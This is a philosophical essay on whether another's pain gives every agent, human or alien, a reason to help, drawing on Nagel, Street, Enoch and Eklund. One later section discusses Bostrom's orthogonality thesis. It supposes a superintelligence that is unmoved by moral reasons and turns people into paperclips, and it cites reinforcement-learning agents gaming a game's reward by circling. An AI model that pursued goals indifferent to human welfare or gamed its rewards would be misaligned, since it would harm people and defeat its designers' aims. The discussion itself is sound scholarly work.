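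Even if Street's account of pain is right, the visitor may still have a reason to help. She thinks pain is bad because of the sufferer's attitude to it, not the attitude of the person who could help, and the man at the car certainly minds his pain. Someone could accept her definition and still hold that whenever a creature minds a sensation this much, anyone who can stop it has a reason to. Street confines her argument to the sufferer's own reason because she thinks realism about other people's reasons is even harder to defend. But showing that the man's reason depends on his attitude does not show that the visitor's reason depends on the visitor's attitude.

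### Enoch's defence of robust realism

Nagel thinks that his argument depends on whether there could be real truths about reasons. Enoch (2011) argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* that there are. His robust realism holds that some facts about reasons do not depend on anyone's attitudes, practices or nature, and that they cannot be reduced to facts of another kind. Nagel denies that such truths require any strange extra ingredient in the world. When he says that pain is bad from an impersonal standpoint, he means only that anyone able to take that standpoint has a reason to want the pain to stop. A book review in *Utilitas* points out that Enoch, unlike Nagel, Parfit and Scanlon, gives his realism a metaphysical meaning.

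In a review of Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously*, Sepielli explains Enoch's two main arguments. The first is about disagreements. If two people can't agree on a restaurant, they should probably compromise or toss a coin. But if they find a stray dog, and one wants to look for its owner while the other wants to torture it, the first person should not compromise. Enoch argues that if moral disagreements were conflicts of preference, she ought to seek an impartial solution in this case too.

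Sepielli answers that impartiality may already favour her, because the dog has very strong interests too. Enoch would object that being impartial still means counting the other person's wish to torture the dog as a reason to do so, though an outweighed one, when it is no reason at all. Sepielli replies that we can treat everyone impartially without giving weight to every preference, and that we can ignore an "offensive taste". If Sepielli is right, we need not decide whether there are moral facts independent of our attitudes in order to explain why nobody should toss a coin over the dog.

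Enoch's second argument starts from deliberation. When a passer-by wonders whether he ought to stop, he seems to be looking for the right answer, not just waiting to see what he will choose. Enoch thinks we can't deliberate without believing in such answers, and that giving up deliberation is not a rational option for us. He argues that just as we believe in electrons because we need them to explain what we observe, we should believe in reasons if we need them to decide what to do.

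Sepielli is not convinced that we have to trust how things seem when we deliberate. A stick in water looks bent, but someone who knows about the illusion needn't believe it is. People also tend to become more confident of success while carrying out a plan and less confident when they step back from it. The extra confidence may help them act even if it isn't justified. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, also criticizes the comparison with scientific explanation. A good explanation plausibly tells us about the world because the world can be explained, and we would need some similar ground for thinking that the world contains whatever deliberation requires. Enoch replies that we can't justify our trust in explanation this way without already relying on it, so explanation and deliberation both depend on the fact that beings like us can't give them up.

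Neither argument shows that the man's pain gives the visitor a reason to relieve it. An egoist could be a robust realist who believes it is objectively true that each being has reason to relieve only its own pain. Enoch can help defend the claim that agony gives the sufferer a reason to relieve it, whatever he desires, but to extend this reason to others we have to show that it doesn't matter whose agony it is.

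### Whose pain is it?

Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, argues that when a person suffers, his awareness of how bad the pain is does not involve the thought that it is his own. His attitude is, in effect, "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it." If so, someone who considers his pain from outside can fully share that attitude. Nagel also points out that the alternative is odd, because a man with a headache would have to believe that he has a reason to take an aspirin, but that there is no reason for him to have one.

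Nagel may be right about what it is like to be in pain, but this doesn't settle who has a reason to end it. A runner near the end of a race may think only about reaching the line, not about herself. The spectators can understand this, but they have no reason to reach the line themselves. Similarly, a man in pain may think only "This must stop" because he doesn't need to remind himself whose pain it is.

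Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that Nagel hasn't shown that the awfulness of pain is agent-neutral. If two men each owe a hundred pounds, their debts are equally large, but each has a reason to pay only his own. Likewise, two pains could be equally awful, yet each could give only the person who feels it a reason to relieve it. Nagel could answer that a debt is obviously connected to one person, because he borrowed the money, and that no similar connection would give only one person a reason to relieve a burn. The egoist will reply that there is such a connection, because only one person feels the burn.

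Sidgwick took this reply seriously. He thought we can argue with an egoist who claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the Universe, because the egoist has no grounds for thinking that it is a more important part of the good than someone else's. But Sidgwick did not think any proof could move an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. The distinction between one person and another is real, and it seemed reasonable to Sidgwick that each of us should have a special concern for his own life. He ended up believing in both impartial benevolence and the rationality of self-interest, and could not reconcile them.

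Parfit thinks the egoist's position is unstable. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes self-interest as a view under attack from two sides, which must give way to either a more objective or a more subjective view. Suppose the egoist asks why he should care about pain he will never feel. A subjectivist can ask him why he should care about pain he doesn't feel now. If he answers that his future pain will be just as bad, Nagel can say the same about the man at the car.

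Adams (1989) replies that the egoist doesn't need a special argument for giving rational importance to the difference between himself and others. Parfit has no argument for giving rational importance to pain but not to the smell of eucalyptus, either. Parfit would say that his own distinction is obviously right and the egoist's isn't, but Adams points out that this is again an appeal to intuition.

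Most people intuitively agree with Nagel about the hospital case. Someone who understood that his neighbour was in agony and sincerely saw no reason to want it to stop would seem to be missing something, even if we couldn't prove it to him. Nagel admits that he finds his claim self-evident and so has trouble finding anything more certain to support it. He thinks anyone who denies it has the burden of proof. This is reasonable if we already find the claim obvious, but it gives an egoist no new reason to accept it.

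Korsgaard offers an alternative to both views. She thinks values are intersubjective, rather than subjective or objective, and arise from relations between people. The man's pain would then become a reason for the passer-by because the two can share reasons. That claim depends on the argument about public reasons that she used against the egoist.

### Good for the sake of someone we care about

The egoist assumes that what is good for a person gives that person a special reason to pursue it. Most philosophers have agreed, but Darwall denies it in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). On his theory, something is good for a person if and only if everyone who cares about her should want it for her sake.

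Applied to the man at the car, Darwall's theory implies that anyone who cares about him should want his hand to be free, whether that is his wife, a nurse or a sympathetic visitor. This removes one reason for thinking that a person's good concerns only that person. The man himself is one of the people who might care about him. If he hated himself and didn't care what became of him, the fact that release would be good for him would not by itself give him a reason to seek it. So the theory also casts doubt on the claim that agony gives its sufferer a reason whatever his attitudes are.

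The theory gives the last visitor no reason either, because it describes what x should want if x cares about the man, and the visitor does not care. The visitor could still agree that release would be good for him, just as someone with no interest in gardens can agree that a rose needs water.

Darwall adds the Kantian claim that a person's well-being matters because the person matters. If the man is worth caring about, the visitor should care about him, and if it did care, it should want him to be free. It may not follow that the visitor should want him to be free, though it seems to, because this kind of inference can go wrong. Suppose a nephew ought to visit his aunt, and that if he is going to visit her, he ought to tell her he is coming. If he isn't going to visit her, it doesn't follow that he ought to tell her he is coming.

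Darwall has a good answer to this. Telling the aunt is pointless if her nephew stays at home, but freeing the man's hand is just as worthwhile if the visitor does not care about him. So if the man's worth gives the visitor a reason to care about him, it probably also gives the visitor a reason to lift the handle.

But the reason would then come from the man's worth, and we would need an argument that every rational being has to recognise this worth. Kant and Korsgaard had difficulty providing one. The worth of persons also seems too narrow to explain why we should help a dog with its paw caught in the door, even though we can care about the dog for its own sake.

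### The boat to Bermuda

Street's main argument against realism concerns how human beings came to have their values. Most people think that the survival of their children matters, that they should do more for their own children than for strangers, and that they should return favours. Street thinks natural selection explains much of this. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. In her view, selection acted on tendencies simpler than complete moral judgments, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, and these tendencies influenced the judgments human beings later made.

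Street then asks realists how this process relates to the independent truths about value they believe in. If there is no relation, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Careful reflection wouldn't help, Street argues, because we can only test some of our values against others, and selection has influenced all of them.

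The realist can instead say that evolution helped us to see the truth. Parfit suggested that just as evolution selected cheetahs for their speed, it may have selected us for our ability to respond to reasons. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Ancestors who judged that they should look after their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the judgment was true. An ancestor who failed to notice a predator might be eaten, but it is hard to see how failing to notice an independent truth about value would have harmed him. Street's explanation also accounts for our tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't say we acquired it by seeing the truth.

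Enoch replies that our values can match the truth even if the truth did not cause them. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favours creatures that value their survival, so it would lead them to a true belief even if they could not detect the truth. A realist could similarly say that if pain is bad, creatures that evolved to avoid it would also have evolved to believe something true.

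Sepielli asks what entitles Enoch to begin by assuming that survival is good, since Street has put all such judgments in question. Realists can answer that we can't check any of our basic abilities without using them. We rely on our eyes, for example, to find out how well eyes work. Street thinks the two cases are different, because the best explanation of why it helped our ancestors to see predators has to mention actual predators, while her explanation of why they valued survival doesn't have to assume that survival is good.

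Other replies attack different parts of Street's argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral facts are flawed. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses the common response that if Street's argument worked, it would also show that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes, which seems absurd. Street herself thinks her argument extends to reasons for belief. Graber (2012), in *Medusa's Gaze Reflected*, poses a Darwinian dilemma for anti-realists like Street. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that Scanlon's form of realism doesn't need the truth-tracking that Street attacks, but faces another version of the dilemma.

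A follower of Sidgwick could also point out that we would expect evolution to favour concern for relatives and for those who can reciprocate, and that it does not obviously favour impartial concern for strangers. So we may have reasoned our way to the judgment that a stranger's agony matters as much as a brother's. Street would reply that we reasoned from other values, perhaps by noticing that we had no good reason to treat strangers differently. She would add that those values are open to the same doubt.

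Her argument makes it harder for a realist to explain how we could know that the man's agony gives the visitor a reason, unless we may rely on some judgments about value from the start. It doesn't show that his agony gives the visitor no reason.

### Would another species find the same reasons?

Street asks us to imagine that we had evolved differently. If we were more like lions, males might often feel that the circumstances called for killing other males' young, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we were more like social insects, we might care a great deal about the community and hardly at all about our own survival. She thinks our considered moral judgments would have been different too.

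If Street is right about value, these beings would not be overlooking anything. If robust realism is true, there is a reason not to kill the cubs even if nobody in that species ever discovers it, and realism doesn't guarantee that anyone would.

Vacchablogga's *Moral realism and alien invasions* (2019) argues that aliens would be more likely to share our moral beliefs if moral realism were true. Intelligent aliens would probably know that nothing can travel faster than light, because anyone can discover this fact. They might also discover that enslaving intelligent creatures is wrong, if that is a fact too, but if it depends on human attitudes, they would be no more likely to believe it than to share our sense of humour. Aliens that had evolved under similar pressures might still agree with us, but the blog post argues that agreement is more likely if there is also a moral truth to discover.

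The comparison with physics may be too optimistic. Visitors could not have reached Earth if they were badly wrong about physics, but they could have reached it while being wrong about how to treat us. If Enoch's explanation is correct, evolution gives a species true beliefs about value only where those beliefs happen to help it survive. Visitors that evolved to avoid injury would probably know that their own pain is bad, but they might never have come to see that ours is bad too.

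A visitor that believed its own pain was bad might reach Nagel's conclusion by asking why it was bad and whether the answer applied to anyone else. Whether it did would depend partly on how it reflected and what else it believed. Street describes an alien investigator who understands what values are, has completely different ones from ours, and is persuaded by her arguments against realism. She thinks different species could agree about the nature of value while disagreeing about what is valuable.

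### A being that has never felt anything

Some beings might be unable to discover that pain is bad. A visitor that reasons and plans but has never felt anything would not know what pain is like, unlike the last visitor in our table. It would know that the man's nerves are sending certain signals, that he is shouting, and that he would stop if someone lifted the handle.

In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2010) argues that an agent who experiences pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge. He builds on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but seems to learn something when she first sees something red. Similarly, an agent who had read every textbook on pain might say, on first burning its hand, "So that is why people think it is bad." Kahane uses this against internalism about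 reasons, since the agent seems to discover a reason and not merely acquire a new desire.

But the agent may instead be learning what explains people's behavior, since it now understands from the inside why they pull their hands away from stoves. An internalist can say that this is all it learns, and that it has a new reason only because it now wants very much to avoid being burned. Even if the agent does learn that pain is bad, an egoist will say that it has learned this only about its own pain.

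Even if Kahane is right, the unfeeling visitor may still have a reason to help, just as Williams's gin drinker has a reason not to drink from a bottle of petrol that he believes is gin. But the drinker would understand the danger if someone told him about the petrol, whereas the visitor may lack the experience it needs to understand why pain matters.

We need to distinguish two abilities. One is the ability to respond to reasons at all. A falling rock lacks it, so the man's pain can't be a reason for the rock to change course. Nagel seems to require at least this ability, since he speaks of reasons for anyone capable of viewing the world objectively. The unfeeling visitor has it, because it weighs evidence and makes plans.

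The other is the ability to grasp this particular reason as someone who has felt pain can. A being probably does not need this ability to have the reason. A person who has never seen colours can learn from others that a certain berry is red and that the red ones are poisonous, and he then has a reason not to eat it that he can act on. The unfeeling visitor could likewise learn from us that pain is terrible. It could notice that many kinds of creatures try to escape from injuries and will give up almost anything to do so. It might conclude from this evidence that the man's condition is bad, even though it could not imagine what the condition is like.

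If the visitor could not form the idea that anything was good or bad for anyone, and no evidence or teaching could give it that idea, it could not act on the reason to relieve the man's pain. It then seems wrong to say that the visitor has that reason, though the man's pain and the visitor's failure to relieve it would still be regrettable in some way. So a being probably needs some way of recognising a reason to have it, but it needn't have felt what the sufferer feels.

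### Why neither of them has to be human

The argument also applies to sufferers who are not human. Sidgwick held, as Bentham and Mill had before him, that we should consider the feelings of every being capable of pleasure and pain, because this fits best with the universality of the utilitarian principle. If a visitor caught its own limb in a car door, its agony would give us a reason to free it, whether or not it belonged to our species.

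The helper doesn't have to be human either. The argument is that because agony is bad, anyone who can end it has a reason to do so, and the only other condition we have found is that the helper must be able to recognise reasons. Williams thought it was enough to say "it's a human being" when we rush to a fire. Nagel would say that the people inside matter because of what will happen to them, so a passing visitor who isn't human also has a reason to call the fire brigade.

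The argument works less well for other parts of well-being. Nagel thinks pleasure and pain are a special case, because we don't choose to dislike pain. He doesn't think it's irrational to want to run twenty-six miles without stopping, but other people's desire to do so gives him no reason to want them to succeed. Likewise, if well-being consists in fulfilling one's desires, finishing the river chart might be good for the visitor without giving us a reason to help. But if failure would make the visitor miserable, its misery would give us a reason to help.

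So a visitor could have a reason to relieve our pain but not to help us run marathons or write novels. Sidgwick can avoid this limit because he thinks happiness is the only ultimate good, so we can judge a project by how much happiness it brings. Someone who thinks knowledge or friendship is good for us in itself would need to argue separately that a being who doesn't share in our friendships has a reason to promote them.

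### The same reason for all four

The human raised in isolation has a reason to open the door because doing so would end the man's agony. Lacking a community does not remove that reason. The isolated human has presumably felt pain too, so he has no special difficulty understanding what is wrong.

The human without empathy has the same reason. He may find it hard to see how important that reason is, since the man's face has little effect on him, but he knows what it is like to be hurt. On Darwall's definition alone, he might have no reason to help, because he doesn't care about the man, but Darwall's claim about the worth of persons would give him one.

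The sympathetic visitor has a reason to help the man that would remain even if its sympathy disappeared. Sympathy makes it notice him and want to help, and perhaps helps it see how bad his pain is. Unlike Foot's theory, this argument doesn't require us to find out whether sympathy is normal for the visitor's species.

The last visitor has as much reason as the others to lift the handle. It understands pain, can act on reasons and could free the man with almost no effort. If the visitor asked why the man's pain should matter to it, Nagel could only tell it to consider how awful the pain is. Someone who shares Nagel's intuition will think this answers the question, but an egoist will think Nagel has merely repeated his claim.

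## A being that is unmoved by the reasons, or that uses other concepts

Suppose Nagel is right that the man's agony gives the last visitor a reason to lift the handle. The visitor might still walk on. It might know about the reason but not be moved by it, like the driver who sees the pedestrian and does not turn the wheel. In that case, the visitor is still bound. Or it might never ask what it has reason to do, because it makes decisions with a different concept that plays the role "reason" plays for us. This case is more puzzling, because the visitor could agree with everything we truly say about reasons and still find nothing there to act on.

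### Counting the sand on Boracay

Philosophers who write about artificial intelligence have discussed beings unmoved by moral reasons in most detail. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that an agent could have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to fill the universe with paperclips. Bostrom expects that aliens would care about things like food and injury because they evolved. An artificial mind need not care even about those, so it could be less like us than our last visitor.

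The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His thesis is therefore about which motives an intelligent agent could have, and it leaves open which reasons the agent has. For example, he takes no side on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is irrational, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. Similarly, Bostrom's thesis is consistent with the sand-counter having a conclusive reason to stop counting and open the car door.

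Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. But Bostrom thinks his orthogonality thesis could be true even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them. A machine's desire to count sand, for example, might be strong enough to override those beliefs. Or the machine might never form them, because it lacks some ability needed to grasp moral facts but not to plan. It might even be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

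### Would a clever enough being care?

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines why some philosophers expect a highly intelligent being to be moral. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that a superintelligence, a being far better than us at every kind of thinking, would also be better at moral thinking. Human beings can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so it could too, and it ought to notice that making paperclips forever is not worthwhile. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, an intelligent system would normally acquire both abilities, and removing its moral sensitivity might damage the rest of its mind.

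The evidence for such a connection is not strong. Railton appeals partly to cognitive deficits in psychopaths, but Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found that psychopathy is only slightly related to abnormal moral judgment. In a short summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis and that most of the outstanding ones soon left Germany and Austria. But many of those who left were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they did not need unusual moral insight to see that they should leave.

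Dung grants that a superintelligence would be superb at moral reasoning. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and answer every question about what it ought to do. But he argues that none of this would make it care. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will change that goal only if doing so leads to more paperclips, and doing so would hardly ever have that effect. Similarly, a footballer who wants his team to win may be able to switch his loyalty to the other side, but his present loyalty gives him a reason not to.

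Bostrom lists some exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become compassionate or one that might change its goals so that others will trust it. If the visitor could rewrite its own motives and let us inspect the result, we would know that it meant to keep its promises. This would solve a problem for Gauthier, whose argument for keeping agreements requires the parties to recognise one another's sincerity. But the visitor would have a motive to rewrite itself this way only when it had something to gain from our trust.

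Dung's reply assumes that nothing can motivate a superintelligence unless it serves a goal the superintelligence already has. Williams held a similar view about reasons, but Dung needs only the claim about motivation. That claim is not obviously true of people, who sometimes give up their deepest aims after thinking about them. To explain this, Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is unconvincing, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. He also suggests that artificial systems may differ from us in this respect.

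Dung has some evidence for this from reinforcement learning, a common way of training artificial agents. A system learns by trial and error to do whatever earns the most reward, and its designers decide what earns reward. Dung argues that designers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward they choose, however silly. Some systems have learned to score highly in a video game by moving in circles forever instead of playing it properly, and becoming more skilled did not give them a better goal. But these systems were skilled only at a game, and Dung leaves open whether the much wider abilities of a superintelligence could develop under any system of rewards. He also doubts that the argument extends to systems trained in other ways, which may not have goals at all.

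### The professor who doesn't care

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström suggested a different route from intelligence to goodness. According to motivational internalism, a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated, at least to some degree, to do it. Häggström combines this with two other views:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. We can know them, so a superintelligence would know them.
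3. Whoever sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

These premises are fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. But 45 per cent preferred externalism, the view that someone can make a moral judgment without feeling any motivation to act on it. Realists are also more likely than others to be externalists, so the number who accept both premises may be small.

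Many internalists accept only a weaker view, on which a moral judgment motivates people if they are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Even if every moral judgment came with a motive, a stronger motive could override it, so the machine might be weakly motivated to spare us and still make the paperclips.

In his main reply, Dung grants strong internalism. His example is an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but they say that when she tells her class that lying is wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgment. She may be using "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong", or she may not fully possess the concept. Strong internalism is therefore a claim about when we may describe someone as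 making a moral judgment, and it doesn't predict that clever people will acquire good motives.

Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. The internalist can conclude only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong. As Dung says, "This is not comforting." Häggström's argument fails at its second premise, because if moral knowledge requires moral motivation, we can't assume that intelligence alone would provide that knowledge.

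Strong internalism is also a problem for anyone who thinks that the visitor is bound but unmoved. If nothing could ever move the visitor to help, then according to strong internalism it could never sincerely judge that it ought to. It might therefore be unable to recognise the reason to help. If, as seemed plausible, a being must have some way of recognising a reason in order to have it, the visitor might not have that reason. Nagel could avoid this result by accepting only the weaker internalism, which allows the visitor to see its reason and remain unmoved because it is not fully rational. He could also say that the professor's kind of understanding is enough to recognise the reason, much as someone who has never seen colours can know which berries are red.

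### An ethics of its own

Whether artificial agents have moral reasons depends partly on what they can do. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when we can say that an agent trained by reinforcement learning behaves morally. They distinguish doing the right thing from responding well to the facts that make it right. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most of the doctors have brown eyes does the right thing but does not respond to the facts that make it right.

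An artificial rescuer could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that every car with a trapped person inside happened to have a red handle during the machine's training, and that the machine learned to lift red handles. It will free the man if his car has one, but not because he is in pain. We can't infer from a high reward whether the machine has learned to respond to pain or to red handles. Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that such an agent can't justify what it did except by saying that it maximised its reward, which is uninformative.

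They provisionally call any system a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. This is a sensible definition for engineers who want to prevent harm, but a system could meet it without having any reason to do anything. We could judge such a system morally even though moral reasons would not bind it.

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) sets a higher standard for "AI's own ethics", as opposed to rules that people have given a machine. The system must be able to work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intend to do what is right according to them, and be able to criticise and revise them. Lu does not require the system to be conscious, though he allows that full moral responsibility might require consciousness.

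Lu compares two game-playing machines, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to enormous calculation and to human-written rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo found Go moves that surprised professional players, who then studied and adopted them, so it seemed natural to credit it with some insight of its own. Lu thinks we should likewise credit a machine with its own ethics if its principles are new, no one supplied them, and human beings can learn from them.

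According to Lu, large language models do not meet this standard, because they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next word or part of a word. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a system's capacities matter, and not the process behind them. If a language model could derive and revise moral principles, doing so by predicting words should not disqualify it. Nor should being trained with rewards and punishments, since parents do something similar with their children.

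A machine with its own ethics might not have our reasons. Its principles might forbid wasting electricity but not cover suffering. Lu thinks many familiar metaethical theories would need revision to apply to such a case, because philosophers designed them for human moral talk. He wants to ask how human ethics would look to the machine, as well as how the machine's ethics would look to us. Each side might understand the other's principles perfectly and still act on its own. They might not even disagree, if the machine's word for "right" meant something different from ours.

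### What "right" refers to

Some realists think that moral words refer to ordinary natural properties, which we discover by experience. The American philosopher Richard Boyd defended this view in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Their word still referred to H₂O, because H₂O caused them to use the word as they did, and their experience of it gradually led them to correct their beliefs about it. Boyd thinks "good" refers in the same way to a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as health, friendship and freedom, together with the social arrangements that help these goods support one another.

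Railton's broadly similar theory ties rightness to counting everyone's interests equally. He thinks rightness in this sense helps explain history. A society that ignores the interests of a large group tends to produce discontent, which puts pressure on the society to change. Moral beliefs can therefore improve through a kind of feedback, even if nobody intends them to.

The American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons criticised Boyd's view in the early 1990s with an example called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts Hilary Putnam's story about a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water", but most philosophers agree with Putnam that their word means something different from ours. If one of them says "Water is XYZ" and one of us says "Water is H₂O", both are right, and no disagreement remains once we know the chemistry.

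Suppose that human use of the word "right" depends on whether acts have the best consequences, while its use on Moral Twin Earth depends on whether acts respect certain duties. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, which may explain the difference. Otherwise they use "right" as we do, to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another.

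Suppose that we and they discuss whether a surgeon may kill Sylvia for her organs to save five patients. We say it would be right, and they say it would not. On Boyd's account, we have each made a true statement about a different property, as with water. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because we would have a genuine moral disagreement. If so, "right" has the same meaning in both places, and the property that regulates its use can't determine that meaning.

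A naturalist could answer that we and the inhabitants conflict only in what we want surgeons to do. Two people can have incompatible plans even if everything each of them says is true. And not everyone shares the intuition that the two sides can't both be right, to judge by the students who tended to think that a classmate and a Pentar could both be right about a stabbing. But a naturalist who gives this answer has to admit that learning all the moral truths would not settle what to do about Sylvia, because we would know only that killing her was right in our sense and not in theirs.

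### Reasons and shmeasons

Matti Eklund thinks this problem affects almost every kind of realism. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026) restates an argument from his 2017 book. Suppose there is a concept ought* that guides its users' decisions as "ought" guides ours, but applies to different acts, so that we ought to do one thing and ought* to do another. We can say that we ought to do what we ought to do, but users of the other concept can say just as truly that they ought* to do what they ought* to do.

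We also can't break the tie by saying that there are better reasons to follow "ought", because beings with other concepts may use a concept reason* as well. Philosophers sometimes call these alternatives "shmeasons", after Enoch's "shmagents". Suppose our last visitor uses such a concept, and that a shmeason to do something is a fact that shows that doing it would help complete a chart of the Earth's rivers. The visitor weighs shmeasons when it deliberates, gives them when it advises its friends, and criticises itself when it ignores them.

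| Question | In terms of reasons | In terms of shmeasons |
|---|---|---|
| Does the man's pain count in favour of lifting the handle? | Yes, it is a strong reason | No, it is not a shmeason |
| Does an uncharted river nearby count in favour of walking on? | At most it is a weak reason | Yes, it is a strong shmeason |
| Which concept should guide our decisions? | There is reason to be guided by reasons | There is shmeason to be guided by shmeasons |

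We and the visitor can both accept every entry in the table, but the entries don't settle which column to live by. If we ask which one we should live by, we are already using a "should" from one column or the other.

Eklund distinguishes mere realists from ardent realists. Mere realists hold that some claims about what we ought to do are true independently of what anyone thinks. They can accept the table as it stands, since there may be equally independent truths about shmeasons. Ardent realists also think that reality itself favours acting on reasons over acting on shmeasons. Eklund suspects that many realists are ardent at heart, but he doubts that anyone can even state their view. Suppose they say that our concepts are privileged. If "privileged" is an evaluative word, the visitor can reply that its own concepts are privileged*. If the word is purely descriptive, applying it doesn't seem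 to settle what anyone should do, and the visitor can find another description that fits its own concepts.

Dasgupta, in *From Plotinus to Rorty*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining an isolated community that practises human sacrifice. In the example, we think that an act is right if it produces the most pleasure, and this is true absolutely, not just true for us. It is therefore right to feed atheists and wrong to kill them. The other community decides what to do by asking what is right*, meaning what promotes the will of its god as recorded in a holy text, which calls for the sacrifice of atheists. It is also true absolutely that killing atheists is right*. So even without relativism about truth, our criticism of them is no stronger than their criticism of us.

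Objectivists therefore need a further fact that makes one of these standards the one to follow. Dasgupta argues that no descriptive fact could do this. We may organise our lives around pleasure, but they organise theirs around their god, so we would need another fact to show that our way of choosing a standard was the right one. At some point we must say that one standard matters and that nothing explains why. Dasgupta calls this primitive normativity. He doesn't believe in it, and accepts that no way of living is objectively correct.

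In a later paper, *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, Dasgupta (2025) compares this with the offside rule in football. Whether a striker is offside depends on where the players are, not on anybody's opinion, and a visitor could get the right answer by measuring the distances. But people made up the rule for a game they enjoy, and slightly different rules would classify the same positions differently. He contrasts this with an electron's negative charge, which seems to be a real division in nature, not one we drew. If reasons are like offside, the man's pain really is a reason for the visitor, but the visitor has no more cause to attend to it than a chess player has to avoid being offside.

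### What could favour our concepts?

Realists have tried to break the tie by appealing to what the words mean. Perhaps any concept that guides action the way "reason" does must refer to reasons. The visitor's word would then mean what ours means, and the visitor would be wrong, by its own standard, to think that only charts matter. Believers in universal reasons would like to be able to say this, and it fits what Horgan and Timmons thought about "right".

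But it is hard to see how using a word to make decisions could fix which facts the word refers to. The visitor's word guides it to rivers every time. On Boyd's theory, a word's reference depends partly on what regulates its use, which in the visitor's case would presumably be facts about rivers. In *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, Schroeter and Schroeter argue that we should reject the idea that a concept's practical role determines its reference. According to *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, Eklund himself finds serious difficulties in the idea, though he thinks it is the ardent realist's only potentially defensible option.

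Even if the idea is correct, Eklund thinks the problem could return in another form. Some visitors might have no concept that works quite like "reason". They might sort acts into those that finish a pattern and those that leave it open, instead of weighing considerations. We couldn't translate their words into ours and then correct them, and there would still be two complete ways of deciding what to do.

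A second proposal is that our concepts mark deeper divisions in reality than theirs. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), the British philosopher Timothy Williamson suggests that one community's evaluative words may express properties that are more natural than those expressed by another's. The paper accepts this point but objects that it doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is about how to act, not about truth or reference. Mass is a more fundamental property than being poisonous, but nobody should choose which mushrooms to eat by their mass. Likewise, even if shmeasons turned out to be more fundamental than reasons, we would not leave the man in the car.

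Enoch and other robust realists could say that facts about reasons are irreducible, while facts about shmeasons are only facts about rivers. This would be a real difference, and it may be the best candidate for the primitive normativity that Dasgupta describes, but it would have to matter for what to do. Robust realists would also have to explain how we could know that reasons have this special status, since Street's boat might have carried us to a good island other than Bermuda, where the inhabitants might be just as sure that they were in the right place.

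Eklund considers whether expressivists can do better, since they hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans rather than represent facts, and so do not need to find a favoured property. R. M. Hare, who held a similar view, thought that moral judgments are by nature prescriptions that we must be willing to apply to everyone, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from that. If he succeeded, anyone who made moral judgments would have to accept the result. But the visitor could guide its actions by a different kind of judgment that it need not apply to everyone. Eklund concludes that expressivism has no advantage over other theories here.

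Another objection to Dasgupta is that his reasoning, which he also applies to belief, proves too much. Our word "pigs" refers to pigs, but we could define another relation, reference*, that connects "pigs" with birds. "Pigs fly" is then false but true*, and a community might aim at truth* instead of truth. If nothing makes truth the better aim, science is no better supported by reality than a myth about flying pigs. Dasgupta accepts this conclusion too, but many people will be more confident that science does better than the myth than they are in any step of his argument. In *Dasgupta's Detonation*, Sider (2022) replies to a related argument about which properties scientists should study, and holds that a proper understanding of objectivity answers the challenge.

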